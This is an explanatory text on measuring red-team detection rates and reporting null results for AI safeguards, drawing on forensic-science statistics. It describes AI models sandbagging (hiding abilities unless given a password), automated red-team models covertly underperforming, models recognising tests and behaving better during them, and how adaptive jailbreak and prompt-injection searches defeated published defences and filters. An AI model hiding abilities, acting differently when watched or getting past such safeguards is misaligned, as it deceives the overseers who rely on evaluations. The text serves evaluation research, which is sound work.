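Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024) argue in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* that no pair of error rates can describe a method with three possible answers. For example, an examiner who calls every comparison inconclusive never makes an error but is of no use. The paper recommends publishing the full table of answers for each true state, as in the table above, so that readers can calculate whichever rate they need.

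The full table also preserves the information in inconclusive answers. In Guyll and colleagues' data, examiners called 59 of 911 same-gun comparisons inconclusive (6%) but 323 of 900 different-gun comparisons (36%), so an inconclusive answer was evidence that the guns were different.

A red team's result is effectively inconclusive when the team notices odd behaviour but cannot turn it into a working attack. If a team demonstrates five of ten planted flaws, notes suspicious behaviour around two more and misses three, its detection rate is 50% or 70%, depending on whether the two suspicious cases count as found. The report should give all three counts, and the organisers should define "found" before the trial begins.

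### Planted flaws and auditing games

Organisers can measure a red team's detection probability by planting flaws in a system and counting how many the team finds. They might train a model to drop its safeguards when a prompt contains a certain phrase, or disable a filter for one file type. They must check that each flaw works, or they will count the team as missing flaws that don't exist.

In an auditing game, one group trains a hidden property into a model and another group tries to discover it without knowing what the first group did. In earlier games, such as one by Marks and colleagues in 2025, teams tried to uncover a hidden objective. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues, including staff of the UK's AI Security Institute, asked a team to find models that had learned to hide their abilities during tests (sandbagging).

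One group of three or four people prepared five models for each game. Two of the models underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and three were harmless. To count as a sandbagger, a model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some test with the password, which proved that it was hiding an ability it really had. The planters could also give any model distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second group of three or four then had to say which models were sandbagging. (The paper calls the planters the red team and the searchers the blue team.)

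| Stage | Methods the searchers could use | Person-hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial game, with simple models | Reading transcripts, varying the prompts | 40 | Missed one of the two sandbaggers |
| Final game, phase one | The same, plus measurements of the model's internal activity | 160 | Missed one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagged all three harmless models |
| Final game, phase two | Further training of the models, with up to 16 worked examples per test | 80 | Caught the sandbagger missed in phase one, but classified only two of five models correctly |

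The time limits did not include the hours the searchers spent preparing their methods. For comparison, they also had a weaker model that they knew was harmless. An outside team that could only chat with the model would have had far less to work with.

If the organisers had used only sandbagging models, the searchers' results would have looked much better. The searchers caught one of the two sandbagging models in phase one, but they would have caught both by flagging every model. Including harmless models exposed this weakness. False alarms matter more when a red team reports that a model has a hidden goal or is concealing an ability than when it reports a bypass, because the team can prove a bypass by using it, and the other claims are much harder to demonstrate.

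Taylor and colleagues say they cannot estimate detection rates from ten models and one team of searchers. But their game shows that a capable team with good access and several weeks to work can miss a planted behaviour. After the game, both groups explored other methods together and found some that seemed promising. The researchers do not treat this as strong evidence that the searchers could have won, because by then everyone knew the answers. A red team's detection rate should likewise include only what it found before anyone revealed the flaws.

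### Why a score on planted flaws may not carry over

Planted flaws may be harder or easier to find than natural ones, and Taylor and colleagues give reasons for both. The team that planted the flaws trained the models directly to underperform, so the models never had to write out reasoning that a reader could have caught. Sandbagging that arose by accident might therefore be easier to spot. But a model that sandbags because of its own goals might resist attempts to draw out its abilities, whereas a single worked example was enough to restore the password-locked models to full performance.

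The people who plant the flaws can also bias the score. If they work at the same company as the searchers, they will probably think of the same flaws as the searchers. If they are trying to win, as in the auditing game, they may choose flaws that are rare in practice. Both problems would be smaller if outsiders planted copies of flaws that other teams have found in real systems, but the score would still leave out the kinds of flaw that nobody has found.

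Participants usually know they are being tested. *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity* (Quigley-McBride and Blackall, 2025) reports that this knowledge may make forensic examiners more cautious about declaring a match. A red team in a trial may try harder than usual, especially if it knows there is something to find. Some older firearms studies had a related fault, because every cartridge case had a match and examiners only had to pick the closest one. A trial should therefore include some systems without planted flaws, and the team should not know how many.

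PCAST recommends going further and slipping test cases into an examiner's normal work, as the US Transportation Security Administration does when it sends weapons through airport checkpoints to see whether screeners notice them. A developer could likewise plant a flaw in a system it sends to a red team for routine testing. Someone outside the red team would have to keep a record of the flaw, and the developer would have to remove it before release.

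These recommendations are part of PCAST's advice on proficiency testing, the regular testing of people who do the work. PCAST wants a disinterested outsider to run the tests because laboratories have an incentive to prefer easy ones. The head of the leading US testing company has said publicly that the forensic community favours easy tests. A company that sells red teaming has the same incentive, and might also put its best people in the trial but send others to the customer.

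Detection rates also depend on method. Quigley-McBride and Blackall note that false positive rates for fingerprint examiners range from under 1% to 18% across studies. They argue that nobody can tell how much of this variation comes from differences in procedure, because examiners follow only a loose sequence of steps. Red teams differ at least as much in how they work. If a team has changed its tools or staff since a trial, its old score is weaker evidence about its current work. Morrison (2022) argues in *Advancing a paradigm shift in evaluation of forensic evidence* that only validation under conditions reflecting those of a case can show how well a forensic system performs in that case. By this standard, a trial on a chatbot is little evidence of how well the same team would test an AI agent that can send emails and run programs.

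### Working out result (d)

In result (d), the invented team found seven of ten planted flaws, so its estimated detection probability is 70%, with a 95% interval from about 35% to 93%. A team that finds each flaw with a probability of 35% would find seven or more out of ten about once in 40 trials. A team with a probability of 93% would find seven or fewer about equally rarely. Detection probabilities between these two values are reasonably compatible with the result.

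The interval is wide because ten flaws is a small sample. If the team had found 70 of 100, the interval would run from about 60% to 79%. Few organisers could plant 100 separate flaws for a human team to find, but several small trials over a few years might together provide a useful sample if conditions stay similar.

The interval accounts only for chance. It is calculated on the assumption that the ten flaws are a fair sample of the kind that matters and that finding one doesn't help the team find the next. Suppose eight of the ten were weaknesses to single requests, of which the team found seven, and the other two were universal bypasses, of which it found neither. The overall score would still be 70%, but the score for universal bypasses, which the team was looking for in result (c), would be zero out of two, with an interval from 0 to 84%. Readers would learn almost nothing from the trial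 about the kind of flaw that matters most to them.

If the team had 20 hours for each planted flaw, 70% may understate the share of flaws it can find in 200 hours, but it may overstate that share if the planted flaws were simple.

A suitable statement would be: "In an earlier trial, this team found 7 of 10 planted flaws (70%, 95% interval 35% to 93%). The interval does not account for differences between the planted flaws and any real flaws in this system." The report should add who planted the flaws, what kinds they were, how long the team had, what access it had and whether the trial included any systems with no planted flaws.

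### What a second team adds

If two teams each find 70% of flaws and their misses are unrelated, together they will miss only 9% (0.3 × 0.3). The US Justice Department suggested to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) that two fingerprint examiners' error rates could be multiplied in this way. PCAST rejected this because some comparisons are harder than others, so examiners may tend to make mistakes on the same ones.

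Ulery and colleagues' data support PCAST on wrong exclusions. If the errors had been independent, two examiners would both have excluded the same true match about 0.3% of the time. The researchers estimated the actual figure at 0.85%, about three times as high. A second examiner would still have caught most of the wrong exclusions. No two examiners made the same false identification in either the FBI study or the 2025 study, but other examiners repeated 15% of the wrong exclusions in the 2025 study.

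Red teams often read the same papers and use the same attack tools, so they probably miss some of the same flaws. If both invented teams find the same seven flaws and miss the same three, the joint miss rate stays at 30%. A developer that pays for a second team would do better to choose one with different methods and to withhold the first team's results until the second team has finished.

Comparing two teams' findings can also give a rough estimate of how many natural flaws remain. Ecologists use the same method to count animals. Suppose one team finds 12 flaws and another finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws. If it found half of all flaws, there are about 20 in total. The teams found 16 between them, so about four remain. This estimate is probably too low, because flaws that are easy for one team to find tend to be easy for the other,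 and the calculation leaves out flaws that neither team could have found.

Close agreement between teams is therefore weak evidence that they have found every flaw. Swofford and colleagues likewise distinguish agreement from accuracy for forensic examiners, who can agree consistently and still be wrong.

### Automated red teams and covert underperformance

Automated red teams make detection easier to measure. A program can search a hundred altered copies of a system overnight, which gives a much narrower interval than ten flaws do. The program's detection probability includes its judge's errors, since a successful attack that the judge marks as a failure counts as a miss. Fifty runs of the same program are not equivalent to fifty teams, because every run shares the same blind spots.

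An AI model used to search for flaws may also secretly underperform. Taylor and colleagues cite research showing that leading models can detect some tests, behave differently during them and imitate the performance of weaker systems. They thought basic monitoring would probably catch 2025 models doing this, though researchers increasingly see such monitoring as fragile.

The models in that research were taking tests, not testing other systems. But an automated red team has to write attacks, so a developer may first have to train the model not to refuse. Taylor and colleagues warn that such training might remove only the open refusals and leave hidden underperformance in their place. If this lowered the model's chance of detecting a flaw from 70% to 40%, its log might still look like an honest search that found nothing. An open refusal would harm the report much less, because the team could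 record that part of the search as not done.

Planted flaws can reveal a drop in a model's detection rate if the team mixes them into the real search. A model that usually finds seven in ten but now finds two has either met harder flaws or reduced its effort. A separate trial beforehand is less reliable, since a model may recognise it as a test and work properly only there. The team can also give the model the same search twice, described once as safety testing and once as ordinary debugging. If the model finds a clearly different share of the planted flaws each time, the framing affects the results.

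Reading the logs may not be enough to detect sandbagging. The searchers in Taylor and colleagues' game relied heavily on transcripts and prompting when they misjudged four of the five models in phase one. Further training on correct examples restored the sandbagging models' performance more reliably than the searchers could identify those models, but a red team that rents its searching model from another company may be unable to train it. The team can instead have a person or a different developer's model repeat a sample of the abandoned attacks. For an automated null result, the report should give the number of searches the model completed, openly refused and abandoned, and the share of planted flaws it found in the same run.

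## Reporting a search that found no successful attack

In result (b), the team made 3,000 attempts and an expert confirmed no successes, but the team can't report a success rate of zero. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeded on average, 3,000 attempts would still produce no successes about 74% of the time. The team can instead report an upper limit, the highest success rate reasonably compatible with 3,000 failures.

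### An upper limit for zero successes

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true rate were above the limit, the team would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the limit is close to 3/n unless n is small.

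| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper limit | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

The limit for result (b) is therefore 0.10%, or 1 in 1,000, if the team would have noticed every success. But the expert read only the outputs that the automated judge flagged, and the judge misses 10% of successes. The 0.10% limit thus applies to the rate of successes that the judge would catch, which is 0.9 × p. Dividing by 0.9 gives a limit of 0.11% for all successes. The judge's false alarms need no correction because the expert has already removed them.

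The judge's 90% detection rate is also an estimate. If it came from a test on 100 known successes, the judge might catch only 82%, and the limit would be 0.12%. If the judge caught only half of the successes in the most severe category, perhaps because the dangerous details are technical, the limit would be 0.20%. The team should measure the judge's miss rate in that category.

The chance that the true rate is below the limit depends partly on what people knew about the system before the test, so the "95%" does not give that chance. A second search could still succeed. If the true rate were 0.10%, for example, another 3,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

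The report should also state that the limit is one-sided. The intervals for result (a) left 2.5% in each tail, and the same convention here would give a limit of 0.12% before any correction for the judge.

### When 3,000 attempts count for fewer

Attempts that resemble one another provide less evidence than the formula assumes. Suppose the team tried 30 goals 100 times each, and each goal either always succeeds or never does. The 3,000 attempts then provide only as much evidence as 30, so the upper limit on the share of goals an attacker could achieve is 9.5%. A report of 3,000 failures should also give the number of separate goals and methods.

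Some attempts would have failed even without any safeguard. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, the paper on Anthropic's first filters of this kind, researchers sent a random sample of prompts from their red-teaming exercise to a model with no safety training. Only about 16% succeeded, probably because participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the filters. With both filters in place, 0.5% succeeded.

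If 16% of the attempts in result (b) could have worked on an unprotected system, only 480 of them tested the safeguard. The upper limit on the share of otherwise successful attacks that get past the safeguard would then be about 0.7%, after allowing for the judge's misses. CSET suggests including an unguarded version of the model in tests of safeguards for comparison.

A run with no successful attacks may also be the last of several. Suppose the developer blocks each successful prompt and the team starts counting again. If these fixes leave the underlying success rate at 0.10%, each run of 3,000 attempts has a 5% chance of producing no successes. Over ten runs, the chance of at least one such result is 40%. Reporting only the run with no successes would badly mislead readers, so the report should also give the results of the earlier runs.

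### Attackers who adapt

The upper limit applies only to attempts like those the team made. A developer who runs 1,000 stored attack prompts without a success can report a limit of 0.3%, but only for prompts from the same source. An attacker can look for a prompt that isn't on the list. A universal bypass might be one prompt in a million, which 3,000 attempts would almost certainly miss.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against such attackers. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material the system reads. The original evaluations reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but adaptive attacks, tuned to each defence, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

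Two defences that add to or rearrange the model's instructions let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Developers of another defence had reported a 2% attack success rate on the same benchmark, and the adaptive search reached 96%. The search still succeeded 71% of the time against the most resistant of four filters.

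Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand to rule out scoring errors. They also used a lot of computing power and chose the attack they thought most likely to defeat each defence. Their experiments therefore show that these defences can fail, but not how much effort an ordinary criminal would need.

An attack's success also depends on what the attacker knows about the defence. One defence relied on a check that was supposed to be hidden from attackers. An automated search succeeded 76% of the time without information about the defence and 95% with full knowledge of it. A team that attacked without this information should say so, because the details may leak.

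A failed automated search also does not show that people would fail. On a selection of the tests, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while participants in an online competition collectively succeeded every time. The competition had more than 500 participants, so this does not show that a typical person does better than automated search.

### Why hours of search need a different report

In result (c), experts spent 200 hours looking for a universal bypass and found none. Hours of skilled search are not independent attempts, so the upper limit from the same formula, 3/200 or 1.5% per hour, would not be valid here. Experts learn from what fails, and a bypass that takes 100 hours to develop has almost no chance of appearing in the first ten.

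Counting queries instead of hours doesn't solve the problem. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a bounty programme, which paid outsiders to report flaws in a protected system. Participants sent the system 569,000 queries and found no method that made it answer all the target questions in enough detail. The formula would give an upper limit of about five successes per million queries. But according to a footnote, expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks of this system, with substantial effort and automated tools. A report should put such an exception beside the null result, since many readers will miss a footnote.

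Hours are still useful if readers can compare them with the time other people needed to break similar systems. To do this, readers need the hours per person as well as the total. Researchers at Anthropic know of one universal jailbreak that took 100 hours to find. If ten people spend 20 hours each, the total is 200 hours, but none of them has worked long enough to find a jailbreak like that alone. Two people who spend 100 hours each might find one. Readers also need the team's detection probability, since 200 hours from a team that usually misses such flaws is weak evidence.

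### A null result from thousands of hours

Anthropic's first bounty programme for its filters is probably the best-documented null result in AI red teaming. Of the 405 people invited, about 183 actively looked for a single method that would make the model answer ten prohibited questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high as an unrestricted model's. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report and told participants how the filters were built. For most of the programme, participants could learn which answers had passed and try once more.

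None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. Anthropic estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417), or about 26 hours per active participant. It based the estimate on usage logs and adjusted it using participants' own accounts of their hours, so the true figure may be lower. The paper's headline figure is more than 3,000 hours, which is sensible for an uncertain estimate because it is close to the bottom of the interval.

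The result also depended on how Anthropic defined success. Nine reports contained answers to more than six of the ten questions at the half-score threshold. Under a stricter test that required as much detail as an unrestricted model provides, no report contained answers to more than five. Willison (2025), a software developer, was disappointed that the programme aimed only for a single universal jailbreak, because a method that works on some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. A red-team report should therefore give the best partial result along with the null result.

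One report did appear to contain a universal jailbreak. The researchers traced it to an error that let up to 128 tokens (words or parts of words) through after the output filter had flagged them, and they did not count it against the filters. That is reasonable for a study of the filters themselves, but an attacker would still have received the text. The null result therefore applied to the filters, not to the whole system as participants used it.

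The tested version was also far too strict for ordinary use because it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service. A more practical version would have to let more through and might be easier to bypass.

### What later searches found

Anthropic opened a public challenge on 3 February 2025, shortly after publishing the null result. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* gives the results. The 339 participants had more than 300,000 chats with the system and had to get past eight questions. On 9 February, Jan Leike of Anthropic announced that someone had passed all eight levels after participants had spent about 3,700 hours in total, but that nobody had found a universal jailbreak (The Decoder, 2025). When the challenge closed the next day, four teams had passed every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

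The challenge had different participants and questions from the earlier programme, so it does not prove that the first group overlooked the same flaw. But it suggests that a few thousand hours without a successful attack are weak evidence that the next few thousand will go the same way. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* acknowledges the universal jailbreak, but people who read only the original paper will not learn of it. Developers should add later successful attacks to the report that contains the null result.

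In January 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++* reported further tests of four systems, this time with eight questions. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that succeeds on more than five of the eight.

| Safeguard | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks that answered all eight | Time to find them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for prompts and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 hours on average for the 4 |
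| One filter that reads prompt and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 hours for the 1 |
| A cheap filter, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 in the programme | 33 hours on average for the 5 |
| Production system, which also uses the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 30 hours for the 1 |

The system in the first row used the same basic design as the one in the original null result, but Anthropic had built its filters from a different model and set them to refuse far fewer harmless requests. Its 13 high-risk vulnerabilities show that the null result did not carry over to another system of the same basic design. Given the differences in the filters, the original system might not have failed in the same way.

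The production system had the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities per query, but the counts are small. At the rate in the first row, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time even if queries are independent. The new system may well be stronger, but this comparison alone is not firm evidence of it.

The researchers also state that nobody found a universal jailbreak of the production system in about 1,736 hours. Here they mean a jailbreak that got the system to answer all eight questions in half the detail of an unprotected model. Elsewhere, they define a universal jailbreak as a method that consistently works on a majority of the target questions. The one high-risk vulnerability worked on at least six of the eight, so it would arguably meet that definition. Readers need to see the threshold beside the words "no universal jailbreak".

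### Why the version and the kind of effort matter

Outside testers have also broken the safeguards of major AI systems. In late 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute reported weaknesses in every system it tested, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025). The time it needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen about 40-fold, from minutes to several hours. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that attacks on the strongest safeguards took longer for certain categories of malicious request. A null result in one category should therefore not reassure readers about the others.

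The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes how the Institute later developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the Institute could not verify the final version. A report on that version could not properly cite the Institute's test as evidence that the updates worked or that they failed.

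For its next model, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* reported more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, equivalent to running one chip for about 80 years. The figure can't be compared with hours of human work, and it doesn't show how varied the attacks were. According to the security company Penligent, the Institute still found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and blocked those attacks, and the Institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

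Null results also go out of date when the system changes. In May 2025, Anthropic ended one bounty programme and started another to test its filters on the new Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025).

### How instructions affect what a team finds

A team may also find little because of the instructions its organisers gave it. The review of 228 exercises by Feffer and colleagues identified 13 ways such exercises differ, including how long the instructions are, whether they give examples, and whether they define the harm. Instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words. Two exercises that tested the same system for the same harm could have almost entirely different instructions. Some published reports did not describe the instructions.

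The five sets of instructions in the experiment came from exercises by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. An AI model rewrote each set to target harm to people's autonomy, physical harm or psychological harm, with varying levels of detail. For physical harm, the broadest version named only "physical harm", the middle one named loss of life, and the most precise one added instructions for making a particular poison.

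For each of the 45 resulting versions, an automated attacker wrote 100 prompts and refined them against five AI models. After the researchers removed failed responses, 20,812 of the 22,500 attacks remained. Another AI model scored each response out of ten, and six or more counted as a success.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Examples | 21.7% with, 14.4% without |
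| Definition of the harm | 15.1% with, 18.7% without |
| Length | 18.0% short, 14.9% medium, 19.2% long |
| Detail in naming the risk | 18.3% broad, 16.1% middle, 17.3% precise |

The effect of detailed instructions varied by type of harm, which the averages don't show. Precise instructions had the highest success rate for psychological harm, but the lowest for physical harm and harm to autonomy. On one well-guarded model, attacks for physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time with broad instructions and about 5% with more detailed ones. The researchers suggest that explicitly naming a severe harm triggered refusals. A team with precise instructions could therefore have reported less than half the success rate of a team with broad ones on the same model.

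The researchers deliberately varied only the kind of harm and the level of detail. The examples and definitions came with the original instructions, so their apparent effects may partly reflect other differences among the five sets. The results also depend on a single AI judge. The main patterns remained when the researchers repeated the experiment with a leading commercial model as the attacker, and separately as the target.

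The four instruction features in the table account for only about 6% of the variation in the researchers' statistical model. The largest difference, between instructions with and without examples, is a factor of about 1.5. That is small compared with the rise from 1% to more than 95% when Nasr and colleagues replaced fixed attacks with adaptive ones, although the two studies are not directly comparable. A weak attack method can probably distort a null result much more than poor instructions can.

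Still, Feffer and colleagues are right that finding few harms is evidence about the instructions as well as the model. Instructions also determine which harms a team looks for, and an exercise can't rule out harms that nobody asked about. The researchers argue that a success rate can't be interpreted without the instructions. If publishing the instructions in full would help attackers, they recommend describing them using the 13 features.

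### Systems that recognise a test

A null result can also mislead if the system behaves better during a test than in use. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. This problem is separate from that of an AI attacker searching badly on purpose.

If an AI agent recognises tests, the reported upper limit on its failure rate can be much too low. Suppose a red team gives an agent 3,000 opportunities to leak confidential files, and it never does. If the agent recognised 90% of these situations as tests and always behaved well in them, only the other 300 attempts show how it behaves when it does not recognise a test. The upper limit on its leak rate in such situations is then 1%, not 0.1%. If it recognised all 3,000, the team has learned nothing about how it behaves when it believes the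 situation is real.

Test recognition matters most when the null result depends on the model's own behavior, such as refusing a request or leaving files alone. It matters less when a separate filter blocks the attacks, because the filter should treat the same text the same way in a test and in ordinary use. A report should therefore specify whether the model or a filter stopped the attacks.

Red teams can make tests more realistic by removing obvious clues that the task is a test, such as placeholder names and invented companies that appear nowhere else. They can also give the model the same task with and without those clues and compare its behaviour. The report should state how often the model's written reasoning mentions a test. The team should not assume that the model failed to recognise the other tests, because it may have recognised them without saying so.

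If the team can't rule out that the agent recognised the tests, it could write, "The agent leaked no files in 3,000 tests. We do not know how often it recognised that it was being tested, so the upper limit of 0.10% on the leak rate may not apply to ordinary use."

### What to state about a failed search

The table lists what readers need to know about a null result. The last column adds invented details to result (c).

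| Item | What to state | Example for result (c) |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The model, safeguards, settings and dates, and any changes since | "We tested version 2 with both filters on, from 1 to 19 June. The developer has since changed the output filter, and we have not retested it." |
| Success criterion | What would have counted as a success, and the best partial result | "A universal bypass had to get usable answers to at least six of eight questions. Our best method managed three." |
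| Access | How the team used the system and what it knew about the safeguards | "We could send prompts automatically and knew how the filters worked, but could not see their scores." |
| Skills | The team's relevant experience, and any important gaps | "All four testers had bypassed AI filters before. None was a chemist." |
| Hours | The total, the hours per person, and how the team measured them | "Time sheets show 200 hours: 60, 55, 45 and 40." |
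| Budget | Spending on queries, computing and rewards | "We spent $2,000 on queries and offered no bonus for a success." |
| Instructions | The text, or its length, examples, definitions and named risks | "The two-page instructions defined the harm and gave three examples." |
| Stopping rule | When and why the search ended, and the results of earlier rounds | "We set the limit of 200 hours in advance. There were no earlier rounds." |
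| Comparison | Whether the same requests worked without the safeguard | "With the filters off, the model gave usable answers to all eight questions." |
| Not tried | Methods, languages, tools and uses that the team left out | "We did not use images, languages other than English or automated search, and we did not test the system as an agent." |

For a count such as result (b), the report should also give the number of attempts, the number of separate goals, the upper limit on the success rate, and the judge's miss rate. For example, "We made 3,000 attempts and confirmed no successes. If the attempts were independent, the 95% upper limit on the success rate for attempts like these is 0.11%, after allowing for a judge that misses 10% of successes. This limit does not apply to attackers who adapt their methods to the safeguard."

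The list of what the team did not try may be the most useful part of the report for the next red team, though a public version may have to describe the gaps in general terms.

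## Stating the strength of evidence as a likelihood ratio

Readers of result (c) know that a failed search is more probable if no universal bypass exists than if one does. With a likelihood ratio, they also know how much more probable it is. The ratio is the probability of the evidence if one proposition is true, divided by its probability if a competing proposition is true.

*Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (Lund and Iyer, 2017) introduces the likelihood ratio with two urns. One holds 99 red balls and one green ball, and the other holds 99 green balls and one red. Somebody chooses an urn out of sight and draws a red ball. The chance of drawing red is 99% from the mostly red urn and 1% from the other, so the likelihood ratio is 99 in favour of the mostly red urn. A ratio of 1 would mean that the draw did not help to tell the urns apart.

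The probability that the ball came from the mostly red urn depends on both the ratio and how often the person picks that urn. It is 99% if the person chooses the urn by tossing a coin, but only about 9% if the person picks the mostly red urn once in 1,000 times.

### From prior odds to posterior odds

The odds of a proposition are its probability divided by the probability of the competing proposition. If the two cover every possibility, a probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The probability is then the odds divided by one plus the odds, so odds of 4 to 1 give 4/5, or 80%.

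There are two ways to calculate the probability that proposition A is true and evidence E also occurs. One is P(A) × P(E if A), and the other is P(E) × P(A given E). The two must be equal, so:

P(A given E) = P(A) × P(E if A) / P(E)

The same holds for the competing proposition B. Dividing the equation for A by the one for B cancels P(E):

P(A given E) / P(B given E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E if A) / P(E if B)]

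In words, this is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

This is Bayes' rule in odds form. The prior odds express what a person believed before learning of the evidence, and the posterior odds express what the person should believe afterwards.

Forensic experts usually report only the likelihood ratio, because the prior odds depend on everything except the expert's own evidence, as *Providing a Forensic Expert Opinion on the “Degree of Force”* explains. A red team is in a similar position, since a regulator may have confidential reports about the system that the team has never seen.

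### The transposed conditional

People often mistake "this evidence is unlikely if the system is weak" for "the system is unlikely to be weak". Statisticians call this error the transposed conditional, and lawyers call it the prosecutor's fallacy.

*Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies* gives an example in which a comparison between a bullet and a gun has a likelihood ratio of 10,000. If the police have a list of 100,000 guns, each equally likely to be the right one, the prior odds for any one gun are about 1 to 100,000. The posterior odds are 1 to 10, so this gun is probably not the source despite the high likelihood ratio.

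The same thing happens with the automated judge in result (a). It flags 90% of successes and 2% of failures, so a flag is 45 times as probable after a success as after a failure. Only about 1.1% of attempts succeed, so the prior odds of success are about 1 to 87. Multiplying by 45 gives odds of about 1 to 2 that a flagged attempt succeeded, not 45 to 1, so only about four of the 12 flags are likely to be correct.

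Cruder judges provide much weaker evidence. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a red-teaming program that reported many successful jailbreaks, most of which were actually refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. Judges that look for such phrases catch about 90% of successes but also flag about 30% of harmless responses, a likelihood ratio of only 3. If the true success rate were 1.1%, about one in 30 flagged responses would be a successful jailbreak.

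The Forensic Science Regulator suggests that experts add a standard warning to every evaluative opinion. A red team could adapt it: "Our search was more likely to fail if no such bypass exists than if one does. This does not mean that there is probably no bypass. The probability that one exists also depends on other evidence, some of which we have not seen."

### What the failed search in result (c) is worth

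To calculate a ratio for result (c), the team needs two propositions. The first is that the safeguard has a universal bypass that the team is as likely to find as it was to find the flaws planted in its earlier trial. The second is that the safeguard has no such bypass.

The team found seven of ten planted flaws, which suggests it would miss such a bypass 30% of the time. If no such bypass exists, the team is certain to find none. Finding none therefore gives a likelihood ratio of 1/0.3, or about 3.3, in favour of no bypass.

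A reader who thought a bypass was 80% likely to exist started with odds of 4 to 1. Dividing by the likelihood ratio of 3.3 gives odds of 1.2 to 1, or a probability of about 55%. The team's detection probability is uncertain, and its interval of 35% to 93% corresponds to likelihood ratios from about 1.5 to 15.

| Probability of a bypass before the search | After, with a ratio of 1.5 | After, with a ratio of 3.3 | After, with a ratio of 15 |
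|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 73% | 55% | 21% |
| 50% | 40% | 23% | 6% |
| 20% | 14% | 7% | 2% |

After two hundred hours of expert work, the most worried of these readers thinks a bypass is slightly more likely than not. A reader's initial estimate affects the conclusion at least as much as the search does.

A reader who wants a single ratio can average over the possible detection probabilities. If they considered all of these equally plausible before the trial, then after seeing the team find seven of ten flaws, they would expect it to find the next one about 67% of the time. This gives a ratio of 3, so uncertainty about the detection probability hardly changes the best single ratio. It has a much larger effect on how easily new information could change that ratio.

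### Combining the results of several teams

Suppose three teams each have a 70% chance of finding the bypass, and all three fail. If their misses are independent, the probability that all three miss an existing bypass is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. The likelihood ratio is then 1/0.027, or about 37, and the reader who started with an 80% probability that a bypass exists moves to about 10%.

If the teams use the same methods and would all miss the same bypasses, the two extra searches add no evidence, so the ratio stays at 3.3 and the reader's probability stays at 55%. Real teams probably fall in between. If each later team finds one in five of the bypasses that the earlier teams missed, the ratio is about 5 and the reader's probability falls to 43%.

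Even if the teams' misses were independent, the combined ratio of 37 would look more precise than it is. If all three detection probabilities rest on the same trial of ten flaws, an error in that estimate affects all three, and the combined ratio could be anywhere from less than 4 to more than 3,000.

The Regulator warns that experts who wrongly treat results as independent count the same evidence twice. Before combining results, an expert should check that they address the same pair of propositions and that she is competent to evaluate every result. A red team therefore can't multiply the ratio from a search for a bypass by the ratio from a test of whether an agent leaks files, because the two address different propositions. Readers given several ratios may not know whether they can multiply them, so the report should either give a combined figure or warn readers not to multiply the ratios.

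A team also can't multiply likelihood ratios across the adaptive prompts within a single search. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last response, has run one trial. To repeat the trial, somebody has to start again without knowing what the first tester learned. Kaur thinks testers are most likely to misuse likelihood ratios in their own favour by counting adaptive prompts as separate trials. The 200 hours in result (c) are therefore one search with a ratio of 3.3, however many prompts the experts sent.

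### How the propositions change the ratio

The ratio of 3.3 applies only to bypasses of the planted kind, but most readers want to know whether any universal bypass exists. Suppose that any existing bypass is equally likely to be of the planted kind or of a new kind that the team would find only 10% of the time. The average of the two detection probabilities, 70% and 10%, is 40%, so the ratio falls to 1/0.6, or about 1.7. The same search then lowers the reader's probability that a bypass exists only from 80% to 71%.

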